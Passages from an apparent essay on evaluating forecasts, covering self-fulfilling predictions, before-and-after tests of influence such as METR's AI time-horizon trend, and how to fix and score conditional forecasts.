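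A self-fulfilling forecast also hides mistakes because, as King and Mertens (2023) point out in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, it produces no error signal. For example, police may send extra patrols to an area because a computer system predicts a lot of crime there, and then record more crime because of the extra patrols. The prediction looks accurate even if the area has no more crime than anywhere else, so nobody has a reason to correct the system.

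Pessimistic technology forecasts could have the same problem. In the earlier example, a 15-year forecast kept investors away, so nobody would have discovered that the technology could have arrived in 5 years.

To find out whether a forecast caused an outcome, researchers would ideally assign forecasts at random. King and Mertens describe a 1960s experiment that did this in a school. Researchers picked pupils at random and told their teachers that these pupils were about to make unusual intellectual progress. Eight months later, those pupils had gained more on an IQ test than their classmates, though later reviewers have cautioned against overstating the size of such effects. Researchers could not responsibly run a similar experiment on fusion, because they would have to publish random arrival dates.

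Harel's proposal to compare a theory's predictions from before and after people believed it is easier to carry out. METR published its time-horizon trend in March 2025, and many of the models it covers came out before then. Progress seems to have sped up since, but developers were also switching to reasoning models at about that time, so a before-and-after comparison can't show that publishing the trend had any effect. The evidence for an effect would be stronger if similar trends that nobody had publicised kept their old pace.

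### Whether conditions excuse every miss

A sceptic could object that conditions make a forecast impossible to refute, because there is almost always one that wasn't fully met. When a fusion plant fails to open on time, for example, its supporters can say that the money was too little or came too late.

Conditional forecasts are hard to score when forecasters choose the conditions afterwards or leave them vague. The AI Futures Project's latest forecast, for example, assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". If its Superhuman AI Researcher doesn't arrive in 2027, people could argue about whether OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were substantial. The group could prevent that argument by saying now how long a pause would have to last, and at how many companies, to count as substantial.

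Forecasters therefore have to fix both the conditions and their probabilities in advance. Someone who gave Logic III an 80% chance in 1976 would have had a squared error of 0.64, however good the 1998 date was. Blaming Congress would have explained the error but not changed the score. The forecaster should also publish the unconditional forecast, because it can be scored whichever condition occurs.

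Even when all its terms are fixed in advance, a conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition occurs. For example, a forecaster might give a programme a 5% chance of going ahead, and the technology a 99% chance of arriving if the programme does. The programme probably won't go ahead, in which case the 99% forecast can't be scored. Readers can reasonably ignore such a forecast unless the forecaster has scored well on other conditional forecasts.
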